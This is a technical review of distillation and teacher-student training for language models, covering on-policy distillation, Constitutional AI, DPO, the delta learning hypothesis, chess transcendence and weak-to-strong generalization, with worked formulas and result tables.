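Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, question whether the teacher matters. Their student was Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode turned off. Without using a teacher, they gave a fixed score of −0.5 to the 20% of tokens in each answer to which the student had assigned the lowest probability. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose about as much as with scores from a 4B teacher. A fixed score of +0.2 made the student produce gibberish. When Ding and Zhang penalised tokens more heavily where the student was uncertain, the student reached 50.0%, compared with 35.1% for on-policy distillation.

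Making the student's unlikely tokens even less likely moves probability to the tokens it already prefers, which makes it more consistent. That can help a lot if the student already has the ability it needs. For example, training may mainly have taught Patiño and colleagues' Qwen3 student to reason at length with its reasoning mode off, since its answers grew to about 12,000 tokens.

A fixed penalty can't fully explain these results, because it is the same whichever teacher a developer chooses. It doesn't explain why R1-Distill-1.5B improved with JustRL-1.5B as its teacher but not with R1-Distill-7B, or why JustRL-1.5B got worse under both of its teachers. In those experiments, something specific to the teacher must have passed to the student.

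Ding and Zhang also argue that the teacher's scores are unreliable. They counted a score on a final-answer token as wrong if it was positive for an incorrect answer or negative for a correct one. By this measure, 30.6% of a 4B teacher's scores were wrong, and 50.6% of a 235B teacher's. But this count exaggerates how often the teacher misleads the student. A wrong answer can be the most likely one after several mistaken steps, as in Thinking Machines' ice cube example, and a correct answer gets a negative score whenever the teacher is slightly less certain of it than the student.

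Their finding that training on the student's confident tokens achieves almost nothing has another possible explanation. Cao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation*, point out that the standard method shrinks updates for tokens to which the student already assigns a high probability, so a small update doesn't show that the teacher's signal there was useless. Their alternative directly matches the two models' probabilities for the chosen token, which restores much of the lost signal.

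### Training on one problem

Fu and colleagues tested how much the choice of problems matters by comparing training on a single problem, which Thinking Machines had already tried, with training on all of DAPO-Math-17K. The student was R1-Distill-1.5B and the teacher was JustRL-1.5B. After 300 updates, each using 64 answers, the student's average score had risen from 59.1 to 68.5 with one problem and to 69.8 with the full set. After 1,000 updates, the scores were 68.4 and 72.1. Training on one problem produced most of the gain from the full set, even when the student never solved that problem.

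To explain this, Fu and colleagues sorted the positions in the student's answers into 200 groups, using the teacher's internal activity at each position. Answers to one problem covered 71.5% of the groups covered during training on the full set. Answers to 16 varied problems covered 98.9%, and training on them worked as well as training on the full set. The measure is rough, because a group counts as covered whether it contains one position or a thousand. Training on ordinary chat requests with almost no mathematics also worked about as well as training on the real problems.

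This suggests that the student was mainly learning general habits, such as how to continue after a doubtful step, because one problem can't teach many facts or methods. Fu and colleagues' teachers all came from the same model family as their students and had extra training, so these were favourable cases under Li and colleagues' two conditions.

A test by Wang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When models had up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with no training from a teacher, solved about as many problems as the students that had learned from one. The new abilities in Li and colleagues' second condition may therefore often be ones that the student already had but rarely used. The result also weakens the Qwen team's claim that distillation widens the range of problems a student can solve.

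### Teacher quality in pre-training

Developers can also use a teacher during pre-training. The student then reads existing text and learns from the teacher's soft targets at each position, so its own mistakes don't affect what the teacher sees. *Distillation Scaling Laws* tested this with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Its main result is a formula that predicts the student's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts real text, from three quantities:

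student's loss ≈ f(student's size, number of training tokens, teacher's loss)

The teacher's size and training data affect the student's predicted performance only through the teacher's own loss, so two teachers with equal losses should produce equally good students, even if one is much larger. A better teacher produces a better student up to a point, after which the student gets worse as the teacher improves. Researchers call this the capacity gap. As a teacher gets better, its probabilities become harder for the student to match. The gap depends on how well each model can learn, and a difference in size is only one possible cause.

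The formula also shows that distillation is more efficient than ordinary pre-training if the student's training budget stays below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and if the teacher already exists or has other uses. With enough data, ordinary pre-training reaches a loss at least as low as distillation. If a developer would have to train a teacher for a single student, training the student directly is the better choice.

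Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, looked beyond the loss. They pre-trained 24 teachers, in four sizes and on six amounts of text, and used each to train a 1.7B student on 50 billion tokens. The student learned partly from the actual next token and partly from the teacher:

loss = (1 − α) · loss on the actual token + α · forward KL

The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on 15 benchmarks, compared with the same student trained without a teacher.

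| Teacher's training tokens | 0.7B teacher | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8.0B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.8 | +0.9 |
| 30 billion | +1.3 | +1.4 | +2.6 | +4.3 |
| 50 billion | +0.7 | +1.5 | +3.4 | +3.2 |
| 80 billion | +0.9 | +1.8 | +3.6 | +3.9 |
| 100 billion | +0.7 | +1.9 | +3.3 | +3.2 |
| 300 billion | +1.5 | +4.3 | +3.5 | +2.8 |

Even a 0.7B teacher trained on 30 billion tokens helped, although it was smaller than the student and trained on less text. The 8.0B teacher helped most after 30 billion tokens and less after 300 billion, when a teacher the same size as the student helped more. These gains are relative to the student's average accuracy without a teacher, which was 40.1%, so a 4.3% gain is less than two percentage points. Lu and Liu tried six values of α for each teacher and reported the best result, which makes the smallest gains doubtful.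 The decline of the 8.0B teacher is more convincing because it also appears when the student predicts unfamiliar kinds of text. On that text, the teacher's benefit peaked at 8.9% after 100 billion tokens and fell to 7.2% after 300 billion.

Lu and Liu's results agree with the scaling law on text similar to the training data. When the student learned mainly from the teacher, the teacher's loss predicted the student's improvement well, whatever the teacher's size. It predicted performance on other text and on the benchmarks poorly, and there smaller teachers with more training sometimes helped more than larger ones with a lower loss. A developer who chooses a teacher by its loss alone could miss the most useful one.

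Even a modest teacher can help, partly because soft targets are less noisy than real text. *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* (Xie, Schmidt and Duchi, 2026) shows this for simple statistical models such as logistic regression. Suppose an outcome happens with probability p. A student that sees only the outcome gets a 0 or a 1, with a variance of p(1 − p), while a perfect teacher supplies p itself. The variance is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the teacher removes the most noise where the outcome is least predictable. The student with the teacher reaches the same solution as the other student, but faster.

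Xie and colleagues then pre-trained small GPT-2 models on texts of varying predictability. Students taught by a larger GPT-2 reached a given loss in fewer steps, and the reduction was largest on the least predictable text.

Their proof for these statistical models assumes that the teacher is as accurate as its type of model can be. A flawed teacher would also change what the student finally learns, which may be why Lu and Liu's weakest teachers worked best with α at only 0.2. In on-policy distillation, no real text corrects the teacher's probabilities, so the choice of teacher determines what the student is trained to become. For example, JustRL-1.5B returned to its earlier level.

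## A teacher that ranks, judges or criticises answers

A teacher can evaluate whole answers instead of supplying probabilities for the student to match. It can choose the better of two answers, grade one on a scale or write a criticism.

### Constitutional AI

Developers who train a chatbot with human feedback typically collect tens of thousands of judgements about which answers are better. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) replaced the human judgements about harm with those of a model guided by 16 short principles, called a constitution.

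They started with a model that people had trained to be helpful but not harmless. The first stage has three steps:

1. The model answers a prompt that someone wrote to provoke harm. Asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app.
2. The researchers add a randomly chosen principle and ask the model to criticise its answer. It writes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
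3. They ask for a revised answer, and the model now advises against the idea.

The model criticised and revised its answer four times for each of about 183,000 prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful answers. They left out the criticism, so the student learned to give the better answer straight away.

The largest model's written criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated. Large models revised their answers about as well without writing criticisms first, but small models benefited from writing them.

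In the second stage, the fine-tuned student wrote two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model received them as options A and B and chose between them according to a principle, such as which was less harmful. Bai and colleagues used its probabilities for "A" and "B" as the label, so a label could be 70% A and 30% B. This worked much better than treating every choice as certain. When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100% every time, and the student then learned to give extreme answers. The researchers fixed this by keeping the probabilities between 40% and 60%.

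They trained a preference model on these labels and about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness. The model gives any answer a score, which was used as the reward for reinforcement learning.

Crowd workers found the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm, at the same level of helpfulness. It almost never avoided a question and usually explained its objections. Part of this advantage comes from a change in instructions. The workers who made the human judgements, in an earlier project, had rewarded evasive refusals, while those in the new test were told to prefer refusals with an explanation.

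### Direct preference optimisation

Constitutional AI needs a separate preference model and then reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization*, or DPO, trains the student (2023) on pairs of answers without either. Suppose every answer y to a prompt has a reward r(y), and we want a student that earns high rewards while staying close to a reference model, usually the student as it was before this training. If R is the reference model's probability for an answer, then the ideal student's probability S is

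S(y) = R(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

The number β sets how closely the student must stay to the reference model, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, we can turn this around to get the reward from the probabilities:

r(y) = β · log(S(y) / R(y)) + β · log Z

Nobody can calculate Z, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for two answers to one prompt, so it disappears when we subtract one reward from the other. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) then converts the difference into the probability that the first answer wins, which gives the loss:

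loss = −log σ( β · [log(S(chosen) / R(chosen)) − log(S(rejected) / R(rejected))] )

For a worked pair, take a question from Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*. A company invests $8,000 in software in its first year and half as much in its second, and the student has to give the total. The chosen answer is $12,000 and the rejected one is $16,000. At the start, S equals R for both answers, so the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. Suppose that training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and cuts that of the rejected answer to a quarter. With β = 0.1:

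0.1 · (ln 2 − ln 0.25) = 0.1 · (0.69 + 1.39) ≈ 0.21

loss = −ln σ(0.21) ≈ 0.59

The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other. It would also be 0.59 if the probability of the correct answer had halved and that of the wrong one had fallen to a sixteenth of its starting value. DPO can therefore make the correct answer less likely, as long as the probability of the wrong one falls by a larger factor.

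### Zephyr: a small student and GPT-4's rankings

Tunstall and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face used DPO to train Mistral 7B on GPT-4's judgements. They first fine-tuned it on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then took 64,000 prompts, each with answers from four models and GPT-4's scores for those answers. For each prompt, they used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and randomly picked the rejected one from the other three.

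To find out which steps mattered, the team trained four versions and tested them on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades conversations from 1 to 10.

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench |
|---|---|
| Rankings only | 4.76 |
| Conversations only | 6.64 |
| Conversations, then imitating the top-ranked answers | 6.19 |
| Conversations, then rankings | 7.00 |

Training the model to imitate the top-ranked answers lowered its score, while training it to prefer those answers to others raised it. The version trained only on rankings did badly because it hadn't learned the format of a conversation. With more training, the final model scored 7.34, compared with 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat, which was ten times larger and trained by Meta with human feedback. The final model was still far behind GPT-4 in mathematics and programming.

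GPT-4 scored the training answers and also graded the test answers. Tunstall and colleagues warn that it tends to favour long answers and models trained on its outputs, so the comparison with Llama is doubtful. The comparison between imitation and preference training is somewhat safer, because both used training answers chosen by GPT-4's scores.

### Why two mediocre answers can teach

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argued that the difference between the two answers in a pair matters more than how good either of them is. They first tested this by counting the bold section headings in a student's answers. The student, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, wrote 5.9 headings on average before this training. When they fine-tuned it on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. When they used DPO to make it prefer answers with three headings to answers with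 two, it learned to add more headings rather than to write three, and it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, on pairs of answers from small models. They always treated the larger model's answer as the better one, without using a judge. The table shows average scores on 11 tests, with each small model's own average in brackets.

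| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Student's average |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B (45.8) | Qwen2.5 0.5B (34.3) | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (55.5) | Llama 3.2 1B (38.7) | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B (57.5) | Qwen2.5 1.5B (45.8) | 63.4 |
| Several strong models, ranked by GPT-4o | The same models | 63.0 |

Data from the best pair of small models worked as well as the much more expensive data. But these teachers were weaker than the student only on average. On the MATH test, Qwen2.5 3B scored 63.1 and the student only 31.2, so the student's rise to 42.6 isn't evidence of learning from a weaker model. The first pair provides better evidence. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 66.2 and the student 76.0, yet training the student to prefer that model's answers to those of an even weaker one raised its score to 79.8.

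Geng and colleagues proved that this can work in logistic regression, where a model is a direction in space and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the true one. Suppose the student is 80% accurate and its two teachers are 67% and 60% accurate. If each teacher is an arrow of length 1, the better one reaches 0.5 along the true direction and the worse one reaches 0.3. Training pushes the student along the better teacher's arrow minus the worse one's. This difference has a component of 0.2 in the true direction, so it can improve the student even though both teachers are less accurate than the student.

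The rest of the difference is error. In a space with many dimensions, this error is usually almost at right angles to the student's own errors and does little harm if training stops in time. We can't be sure this holds for language models, because their mistakes aren't random.

Improving the chosen answer doesn't always help. When Geng and colleagues paired answers from Qwen2.5 72B with ones from the 32B or 14B model, the student got worse. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both fell during training, as in the second version of the worked pair. They suspect this fall is most harmful when both answers are far better than the student's own, because the student then learns to avoid good behaviour.

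*Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI used the idea to train a reasoning model. A 7B development version averaged 70.3 on ten tests. Fine-tuning it further on answers from Qwen3-32B lowered the average to 64.5, but training it instead to prefer those answers to ones from Qwen3-0.6B raised the average to 72.9. In this case the chosen answers came from a model stronger than the student, since Qwen3-32B itself averages 83.2. The developers think that imitating these answers did harm because the student had already learned from better demonstrations. The preference training, done with DPO, still helped after reinforcement learning, when a student that had gone through it averaged 74.1 and one that had skipped it averaged 71.9.

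Other developers can't always reuse such pairs without adjusting their training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. DPO on OLMo 3's pairs lowered the model's accuracy until the developers turned off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the sub-networks.

### When the difference is only style

If the same model writes every chosen answer, the student can learn to recognise that model's habits instead of what makes its answers better. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how useful such a shortcut is. If a feature appears in a share p of the chosen answers and a share q of the rejected ones, then guessing from that feature alone identifies the chosen answer with accuracy

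½ + ½ · |p − q|

If the larger model uses bold text in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, guessing from bold text alone which of two answers came from the larger model is 80% accurate. More data from the same two models doesn't reduce this accuracy.

In pairs with a chosen answer from Qwen3-4B and a rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, the chosen answer was longer 82% of the time. When a judge ranked answers from many models, the chosen answer was longer in only 55% of pairs. Training a 1B OLMo 2 student on the judge's data raised its average test score from 38.8 to 43.6. Training on pairs from two fixed models left the average about the same, although students became much better at telling the chosen answers from the rejected ones.

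Using nine models instead of two, still without a judge, improved the average for three of four students. For example, the gain for Gemma 2 2B rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. This supports the explanation, but Curci and colleagues didn't remove the stylistic differences directly, and the results remained well below those with a judge.

Their results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who raised a 7B OLMo 2 student from 50.0 to 55.0 with a single pair of models. The two groups used different pairs and mostly different students, so the method's success probably depends on whether the paired models differ more in quality or in style.

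It is also unclear how much correct answers matter. In an experiment in *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), one model wrote all the answers to 3,500 mathematics problems. The student improved from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, whether the chosen and rejected answers were right or wrong. Even training the student to prefer wrong answers to right ones helped slightly. Either the student learned from some other feature of the reasoning, or some of this small gain came from preference training in general.

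### Criticism that turns a copy into a teacher

A ranking doesn't locate the mistake in an answer, but written criticism can. In Constitutional AI, the criticism affected the student only through the revised answers. Since 2026, researchers have also used it to make token scores:

1. The student answers a prompt, and a judge writes a criticism of the answer.
2. A copy of the student receives the prompt, the answer and the criticism. It then gives its probabilities for the next token at each position in the answer.
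3. Training moves the student's own probabilities, without the criticism, towards those of the copy.

Suppose that, on the earlier question about software spending, the student has written "The total is $" and gives "16,000" a probability of 0.70 and "12,000" a probability of 0.10. The judge has written that the second year's spending is half of the first year's. The copy, which sees this comment, gives "16,000" a probability of 0.05 and "12,000" a probability of 0.90. If we treat each number as a single token, their scores are ln(0.05/0.70) = −2.6 and ln(0.90/0.10) = +2.2.

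The copy is a stronger teacher only because it has information that makes this question easier. Its weights don't contain any more knowledge than the student's. Song and Zheng describe three methods that give the copy such information. OPSD (on-policy self-distillation) can provide a reference solution, SDFT (self-distillation fine-tuning) a demonstration, and SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization) feedback on the student's attempt.

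Moeini, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation*, a paper from September, point out two weaknesses of this approach. The copy may prefer different wording for reasons unrelated to the criticism, and the student would learn that too. Moeini and colleagues therefore compare the copy's probabilities with and without the criticism. If the criticism raises a token's probability from b to f, the token's score is the share of the possible increase that it achieved:

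(f − b) / (1 − b)

If a token's probability falls from b to f, the formula divides the change by b instead. Suppose the right token rises from 0.95 to 0.98 and a wrong one from 0.01 to 0.012. The formula gives the right token 0.60 and the wrong one 0.002. Earlier methods used the logarithm of f/b, which gives 0.03 and 0.18 and so favours the wrong token.

The other weakness is that criticism often becomes irrelevant once the student has committed to a mistake. The researchers therefore had the copy write new answers after seeing the criticism, and trained the student on both these answers and its own.

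The students were Qwen3.5 models with 2 or 4 billion parameters, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote the criticism. The table shows the results in per cent, along with those of SDPO, which the researchers adapted to use the same criticism.

| Test | Before training | SDPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 invented facts | 2.8 | 61.0 | 98.3 |
| Planning for a robot | 57.3 | 73.7 | 82.1 |
| Chemistry | 31.9 | 35.9 | 50.2 |
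| Physics | 53.8 | 54.9 | 66.9 |
| Biology | 22.1 | 27.5 | 28.2 |
| Materials science | 68.4 | 73.2 | 73.7 |
| Using software tools | 47.6 | 59.5 | 61.9 |

The first row measures memory, because the student was tested on the same 20 questions it trained on. It still shows that the method can pass on facts the copy didn't know, since those facts came only from the judge's criticism. The other tests used new questions. The gains over SDPO are large in chemistry and physics, but those in the last three rows are within the margin of error.

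These students had help from a judge, a separate and probably much stronger model that had the correct answers or the rules for the task. Moeini and colleagues didn't compare their method with fine-tuning on correct answers, so it isn't clear how much the criticism helps beyond the answers themselves.

### Is judging easier than answering?

If it is easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, a judge can train a student to become better than the judge. Suppose a student solves a problem 40% of the time and makes two independent attempts. Both are right 16% of the time and exactly one is right 48% of the time. If the judge picks the right one in 80% of those mixed pairs, the share of correct answers among its choices is

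0.16 + 0.48 · 0.80 ≈ 0.54

Learning from these choices can raise the student above 40%, even if the judge could solve only 40% of such problems itself.

Constitutional AI is some evidence for this, because the feedback model was a version of the same language model as the student. Bai and colleagues also found that large models could pick the better of two answers more than 90% of the time on their original set of 221 comparisons, which covered helpfulness, honesty and harm. But to judge a hard mathematical solution, a model may have to solve much of the problem itself. Developers often make judging easier by giving the judge the correct answer, as both DeepSeek and Moeini and colleagues did.

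The argument also assumes that the judge's mistakes don't favour a particular kind of bad answer. Curci and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges preferred longer answers, certain formatting and text similar to their own. Suppose the wrong attempts in the example are usually longer, and a judge that favours longer answers picks the right one in only 30% of mixed pairs. The share of correct choices is then 0.16 + 0.48 · 0.30 ≈ 0.30, so learning from these choices would make the student worse.

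Training can greatly amplify even a slight preference, as it did with the bold headings. Similarly, when Bai and colleagues trained their chatbot for too long, it became overly harsh about harmful requests, or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to such requests. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, and choosing at random among 16 principles made the preference model's scores more reliable.

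A judge can also protect against other kinds of over-training. OLMo 3's developers tried reinforcement learning in which the only reward came from a program that checks whether an answer follows exact instructions. The student got better at following such instructions, but its score fell on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat. Adding other tasks, including chat answers graded by Qwen3-32B, prevented the fall. However, AlpacaEval also uses a model as the judge, so a student can do well on it by learning to produce answers that model judges score highly.

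Tests with fixed answers are better than judged tests for telling whether a student has really improved. In Geng and colleagues' best run, the largest gain was on AlpacaEval, a judged test, where the score rose from 12.2 to 36.1. Scores on the other ten tests rose by about 4 points on average, so most of the overall improvement didn't depend on a judge's preferences.

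## Students that do better than flawed examples: chess and weak supervision

A student can surpass a teacher that acts as a judge, because the teacher only has to choose between answers that the student wrote. When the teacher writes the answers, there is a simple argument that the student can at best match the teacher. Training rewards the student for agreeing with the teacher, and a student that agreed perfectly would also make all of the teacher's errors.

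A student can do better than the teacher it imitates if training leaves some disagreement between them, or if the student picks its answers in a different way. The student may be unable to copy the teacher's errors because they follow no pattern it can learn. Errors that vary between examples may average out. The student may also have learned the right answers in pre-training and need only a rough indication of which task to do.

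### Chess models that outplayed their examples

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) started with about a billion games that people had played on the website Lichess. They trained separate 50-million-parameter models on the games of players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 and up to 1500, so each model's teachers were many human players. Each model learned to predict the text of a game, character by character, without seeing the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

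The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three levels. The model trained only on players rated below 1000 reached about 1450 to 1500, and the one trained on players up to 1300 reached about 1500. A player with a 450-point rating advantage would normally score about 93% against the weaker player. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not get above 1500.

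The first two models beat their limits only when they chose moves at a low temperature. A temperature below 1 makes the probabilities less even, the opposite of what Hinton and colleagues wanted. Near zero, the model almost always plays the move with the highest probability.

### When errors average out

Suppose that in some position the players find the best move 40% of the time, and otherwise make one of six errors, each 10% of the time. A model that has learned to predict them perfectly gives the best move a probability of 0.40. At temperature 1 it also plays that move 40% of the time, so it is no better than they are. A temperature of τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ, and the software then rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the best move gets

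0.40² / (0.40² + 6 · 0.10²) = 0.16 / 0.22 ≈ 0.73

If the players instead all make the same error the other 60% of the time, lowering the temperature makes the model worse. The table shows how often the model plays the best move, in per cent.

| Temperature | Six different errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 73 | 31 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 16 |
| Always the likeliest move | 100 | 0 |

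Choosing the most likely move works like a vote among the players. The best move must be more common than any single error, but it doesn't need a majority.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the ceiling argument does hold at temperature 1. A model that imitates perfectly makes each move as often as the players it learned from do on average. Its average result is therefore the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best player's. The proof assumes that every player is equally likely to have supplied each example.

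In real games, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. By Stockfish's estimate, the chance of winning after an average move rose by 2.2 percentage points, but much of the gain came from a small number of positions. We would expect this if weak players mostly play sensibly and lose through occasional blunders, which differ from player to player.

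Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed because better players make more similar mistakes. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, the moves of players rated up to 1500 did vary less than those of weaker players. But this comparison leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position is unique. The two successful models also stopped at about 1500, so a model of this size may not be able to learn to play much better than that from the text of moves.

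The same vote can also remove a single teacher's errors if the teacher makes them at random. But if the teacher is a language model, its developer can get the same benefit by lowering the model's temperature, without training a student. A fair test therefore compares the student with the teacher's most likely answers. For example, Kim and Rush's translation student no longer did better than its teacher once the teacher used beam search.

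Zhang and colleagues present their result only as the removal of errors. They offer no evidence that a model trained this way can find ideas that none of the players it learned from had.

### Teachers who know different things

Shared misconceptions needn't stop a student from doing better than its examples if people write mostly about what they know. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* with a large network of facts about fictional people and places, which no model could have seen before. They simulated experts who each knew part of the network, and fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on the sentences these experts produced.

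The first experiment reproduced the averaging effect. Each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the rest. With 100 such experts, the model completed over 80% of the facts correctly when it gave its most likely answer.

In the second, the experts had specialities and wrote more often about them. Imagine two writers, one of whom is right about law 90% of the time and about chemistry 30% of the time, while the other has the reverse record. Each is right 60% of the time overall. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that imitates that text is right

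0.8 · 0.90 + 0.2 · 0.30 = 0.78

of the time on both subjects, even at temperature 1. This escapes Zhang and colleagues' proof because the writers are no longer equally likely to have supplied each example. With enough experts, Abreu and colleagues' model came close to perfect accuracy although each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Xiaomi's practice of sending each prompt to a teacher for that subject produces this arrangement on purpose.

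Combining facts from different experts was harder. If one expert knows who runs a company and another knows where that person was born, neither can give the birthplace of the company's head. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing based on which words appear together. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got over 60% right.

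### A small model labels data for a large one

OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments reverse the usual order of strength, because the teacher is the weaker model. Lu and Liu's smaller teachers in pre-training did this too, but their students also learned from real text. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people might one day supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people:

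1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels for a task. This is the teacher.
2. Have it label new examples, and fine-tune a large model on those labels. This is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done. This score is the ceiling.

Their measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

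If the teacher scores 60, the student scores 70 and the ceiling is 80, the PGR is 50%. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0%, but if the teacher were the stronger model, the student's gap recovery rate would be 100%.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing to pre-train as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text or whether one sentence follows from another, students almost always beat their teachers. The PGR was often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the smallest teachers but could exceed 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. Training a series of intermediate-sized models, each on labels from the one before, improved results on the puzzles.

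The results were poor on reward modelling, which means training a preference model like the one in Constitutional AI. The PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. This task is the closest to the problem that motivated the work, because developers use preference models to train chatbots. Fine-tuning the student first on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, raised the PGR by 10 to 20 points.

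### Letting the student disagree

On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues got much better results by adding a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with open-weight models, gives the formula in a simple form:

loss = (1 − α) · loss on the teacher's label + α · loss on the student's own answer

The software first rounds the student's current prediction to yes or no. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.2, which rounds to no. Ordinary training would pull the student's prediction towards 0.7 and change its answer. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.35, the average of 0.7 and 0, so the student's answer can stay "no".

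With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the models were close in size, it did little or made results slightly worse. EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to teach Llama 3 8B. The student beat the teacher on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve, even without much help from the confidence term. Adding the term improved results on 16 of the 21, which could still be chance.

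The term can also preserve the student's mistakes. It helps only if the student is right more often than the teacher when they disagree, which is plausible when the student is far larger.

### What the student already knew

Burns and colleagues' explanation is that the large model could already do most of these tasks and learned from the labels which one to do. On many of the language tasks, their largest models did about as well with five correct examples in the prompt as they did after fine-tuning on correct labels. Larger students also copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them.

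The students did learn some of their teachers' errors. When the teacher was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had gone through the data once. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 points to the PGR on the language tasks, but a developer would need correct labels to find that moment. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that with unlimited data, the student should imitate the teacher perfectly and do no better.

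If this explanation is right, a student without much pre-training should fail to beat its teacher. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points during pre-training. The teachers were 1-billion-parameter models from the same families, and the tasks were judging which answers were more helpful or less harmful. The earliest versions did not beat their teachers. Later ones did, and then the improvement levelled off. The early failures are not surprising, because an early version of a large model may not be stronger than a finished small one. But a version's success was closely related to how easily a simple classifier could predict the right answer from its internal activity, which does support the explanation.

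The teacher can also contribute knowledge. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared students with both their teachers and copies of the large model trained on correct labels. The students resembled those copies more than they resembled their teachers, but had also picked up some answers that only the teacher knew. Gains were larger when the teacher and student models differed more. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a simplified network in which the student has already learned a hard, general skill that the teacher can't learn, and the teacher supplies an easier, specialised one. Too much training on the teacher's labels makes the student forget the hard skill.

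Critics' main objection, which Burns and colleagues also raise, is that GPT-4's pre-training data very probably contained questions like those in the language tasks, along with people's correct answers. An ability that people have never demonstrated in text could be much harder to bring out. As a partial check, the researchers had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, label pictures for a newer model that had been pre-trained without labels. The newer model still did far better than AlexNet.

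A second worry is that large language models, which are very good at predicting what people write, may copy human errors more easily than a small model's errors. If so, the experiments make supervision by people look easier than it will be.

### Which errors a student inherits

Theory gives a precise account of the case where the student can't copy the errors. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, restate an earlier result for students that can learn only certain patterns. If the correct answers are among those patterns, and we measure errors as average squared differences, then

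teacher's error = student's error + remaining disagreement between them

The student's error is lower than the teacher's by exactly the amount that the student still disagrees with the teacher. Suppose a teacher's temperature predictions have a constant error of 3 degrees too high, plus a second error of 4 degrees up or down in a complicated pattern unrelated to the rest. The teacher's average squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. A student that can learn the constant error but not the complicated pattern has an error of 9, and its remaining disagreement with the teacher is 16. A student flexible enough to learn both would have the same error as the teacher, 25.

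A teacher's accuracy therefore doesn't reliably predict its usefulness. A teacher with a large error that the student can't learn may be better than one with a small error that the student can learn.

When the student can't fully represent the correct answers, some of its disagreement with the teacher comes from its own errors. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical teacher labels and an identical student. The student's squared error is 3 lower than the teacher's in one situation and 1 higher in the other. A developer can't determine which situation applies from any amount of unlabelled data, but can do so with a modest number of correct labels.

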